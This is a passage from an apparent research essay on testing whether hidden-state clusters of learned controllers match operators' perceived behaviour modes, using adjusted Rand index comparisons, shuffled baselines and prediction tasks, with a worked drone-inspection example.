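The standard errors range from 0.11 to 0.22, so the averages are clearly above the neutral 3. But they are hard to interpret, because the evaluators saw clips that the researchers had already grouped and described, and only had to say how much they agreed. The appendix describes the procedure in detail but mentions no control grouping. Clips from one game resemble each other anyway, so a random selection from Jumper under the heading "the agent moves towards the carrot" might also have scored close to 4.

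Averages over eight clusters can also hide a weak one. The researchers describe one Ninja cluster as both walking from the left edge to the first jump and preparing to jump to the next ledge when there is no higher one. Ninja still scored highest on whether the clips consistently show the same skill.

Many of the clusters look like regions of state space. In Jumper, separate clusters cover touching a carrot on the left, on the right and below. In FruitBot, the clusters depend on where the agent is on the screen and how far it is from the next wall. People can recognise such situations at a glance, so high ratings are not evidence that the agent follows a different rule in each. The clusters are also so brief that an operator could hardly follow them live. The chance of changing cluster from one recorded state to the next was 11% in FruitBot, 22% in Jumper and 27% in Ninja, which implies average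 dwell times of roughly 9, 4.5 and 4 steps.

Two observations seem more useful to a supervisor than the ratings. In one Ninja episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time while remaining in the cluster for approaching the mushroom. No mushroom was there, but there was a wall on the right, as there is at the end of a level. A viewer would probably have called the agent "stuck", and the cluster suggests that it may have mistaken the wall for the end of the level. In Jumper, the researchers erased a carrot from a screen in the "touching the carrot below" cluster, and the screen stayed in that cluster. The cluster apparently depends on the radar in the corner of the screen, which shows the carrot's direction and distance, rather than on the carrot itself, where people would look. The evaluators' agreement with the description could not have revealed this.

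### A stronger comparison

A better test hides the clusters from the operators until they have recorded their own judgements. They watch recordings that were not used in the clustering and press a key whenever the controller starts to behave differently. The instructions should fit the purpose of the test. Asking operators to mark "meaningful units of activity" encourages them to mark every turn, whereas asking them to mark when they would expect the controller to respond differently is closer to the strict sense of a mode.

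Boundaries alone don't show whether the first and third segments belong to the same regime, so the operators also sort unlabelled clips into as many piles as they like, name the piles, and set aside any clips they are unsure about. Together, the two tasks give each operator's partition of the recording, which the analyst can compare with the discovered partition using the adjusted Rand index.

Agreement among the operators sets a practical ceiling on how well a clustering can be expected to match them. If two operators typically have an ARI of 0.60 with each other, it would be unreasonable to demand 0.90 from an algorithm. The clustering may score higher against a consensus of ten operators than against single operators, because the consensus contains less individual noise. When the consensus is the reference, the fair ceiling is each operator's agreement with the consensus of the others.

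Shuffled groupings set the floor, and the way of shuffling matters. Assigning labels to single seconds at random destroys the dwell times, so almost any clustering with long segments would beat it. It is better to keep the sequence of labels intact and shift it in time, or to take the labels from a different rollout of the same length. This copies the lesson of Pauly and Schwan's comparison between maps, because general habits, such as starting every run in the same regime, then count towards the floor. A clustering's position between the two limits is

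(observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.60, an observed ARI of 0.45 is 70% of the way from floor to ceiling. A similar floor would improve a rating study like the one by Zhang and colleagues, with little extra work. Each evaluator would also rate a few groups in which the researchers had secretly swapped clips between clusters, and the real clusters would have to score clearly higher than those groups.

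Operators also press the key after they see a change, not at the moment it happens. The analyst can correct for this delay by shifting every operator's boundaries earlier by a typical reaction time, measured on practice recordings with known changes. The shuffled groupings must get the same correction. If only three or four people know the machine well, fewer than Sasmita and Swallow's minimum of six, reporting each person's partition separately is more honest than relying on an average.

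Finally, the operators should predict what the controller will do next. Predictions test understanding, whereas ratings may only measure whether people like an explanation. *From Actions to Words* (2025) makes this distinction for written summaries of trained agents. Participants first said which kind of summary they found more helpful, then had to match summaries to a goal-directed, a short-sighted and a random agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) likewise scored participants' answers to questions about a team of agents separately from their ratings of the explanations.

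The prediction test could follow *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025). In one of its studies, 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's behaviour in a simulated world and predicted the next five actions. Another study did the same with scripted agents, each a finite-state machine with known internal states. An analyst could first check the whole procedure on such an agent, because its true modes are known, and then move on to the learned controller. Half of the clips would be labelled with the discovered mode, except that some labels would be deliberately wrong as a control. If labels improve predictions only when they are correct, they give operators information they could not see for themselves.

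These studies of learned agents and of action prediction relied largely on hired evaluators, university recruits and crowdworkers, who first encountered the agents during the study. The pilots in Javaux's work were experienced, but engineers had designed their autopilot's modes. We still need a study in which trained operators or drivers who regularly supervise a learned controller divide up its behaviour before seeing any clusters, and which reports how far they agree with each other. Until then, high ratings from newcomers are weak evidence about what a professional would perceive.

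### An example over 600 seconds

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that inspects bridges. The operators divide a 600-second recording into two regimes, "approach", when the drone flies to an inspection point, and "hold", when it stays there. An analysis of the controller's hidden state finds three modes, A, B and C. The table gives the number of seconds in each combination of regime and mode.

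| | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 240 | 150 | 10 | 400 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 200 | 600 |

The recording contains 179,700 pairs of seconds. The operators and the analysis both put 57,900 of these pairs together, where chance would give about 34,509 and the index allows a maximum of 80,950. This gives

ARI = (57,900 − 34,509) / (80,950 − 34,509) ≈ 0.50.

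Nearly all of the disagreement comes from dividing "approach" into modes A and B, a division the operators did not make. If the analyst merges A and B, the merged mode covers 390 seconds of approach and C covers 190 seconds of hold. The two partitions then agree on 580 of the 600 seconds, or 97%, and the ARI rises to 0.87.

The 97% agreement should be compared with the 67% that would come from labelling every second "approach". Matching an operator's partition by merging clusters also gets easier as the number of clusters grows, and 600 clusters of one second each could be merged to reproduce any partition exactly. The analyst should therefore use one set of recordings to choose which modes to merge and another to compute the agreement. The shuffled groupings should be merged and scored in the same way, or the floor they set for agreement will be too low.

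The remaining 20 seconds may matter despite being so few, depending on how they were spread out. For 10 seconds the controller was already in C while the operators still saw an approach, and for another 10 it was back in A while they still saw a hold. If the drone went to hold and back ten times, the operators were about one second late at each change, which is an ordinary reaction time. If it did so only once, they were 10 seconds late at both changes. The table is the same in both cases, so the analyst also needs to list the delay at each change.

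Whether the operators can safely ignore the division between A and B depends on how the controller responds to their commands in each mode. If the drone only flies a little higher in B and reacts to every command as it does in A, the division is real but harmless, and "approach" is an adequate category for the operators' task.

But suppose the operator nudges the drone to the left to avoid a cable. In A the drone moves aside and then returns to its path, while in B it treats the nudge as a new target and keeps going left. Without a nudge the two modes look the same, so neither the operators nor an analyst with undisturbed recordings would notice the difference. B is active for 150 of the 400 seconds of approach. If nudges came at random moments during the approach, an operator who always expected the response of A would be wrong about 38% of them because of B alone. By the condition above,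 A and B can't share a regime once nudging is part of the task.

Running the controller from hidden states saved in A and in B, with the same nudge each time, would reveal the difference. The prediction test shows whether operators can already anticipate it. If the drone is in A or B and nothing on the screen distinguishes the two, always guessing A's response would be right in 240 of 390 cases, or 62%. Operators who do no better than this are missing a difference that affects their work. If they do much better without seeing the label, they have probably learned to tell A from B by some cue, even though they use the same word for both.
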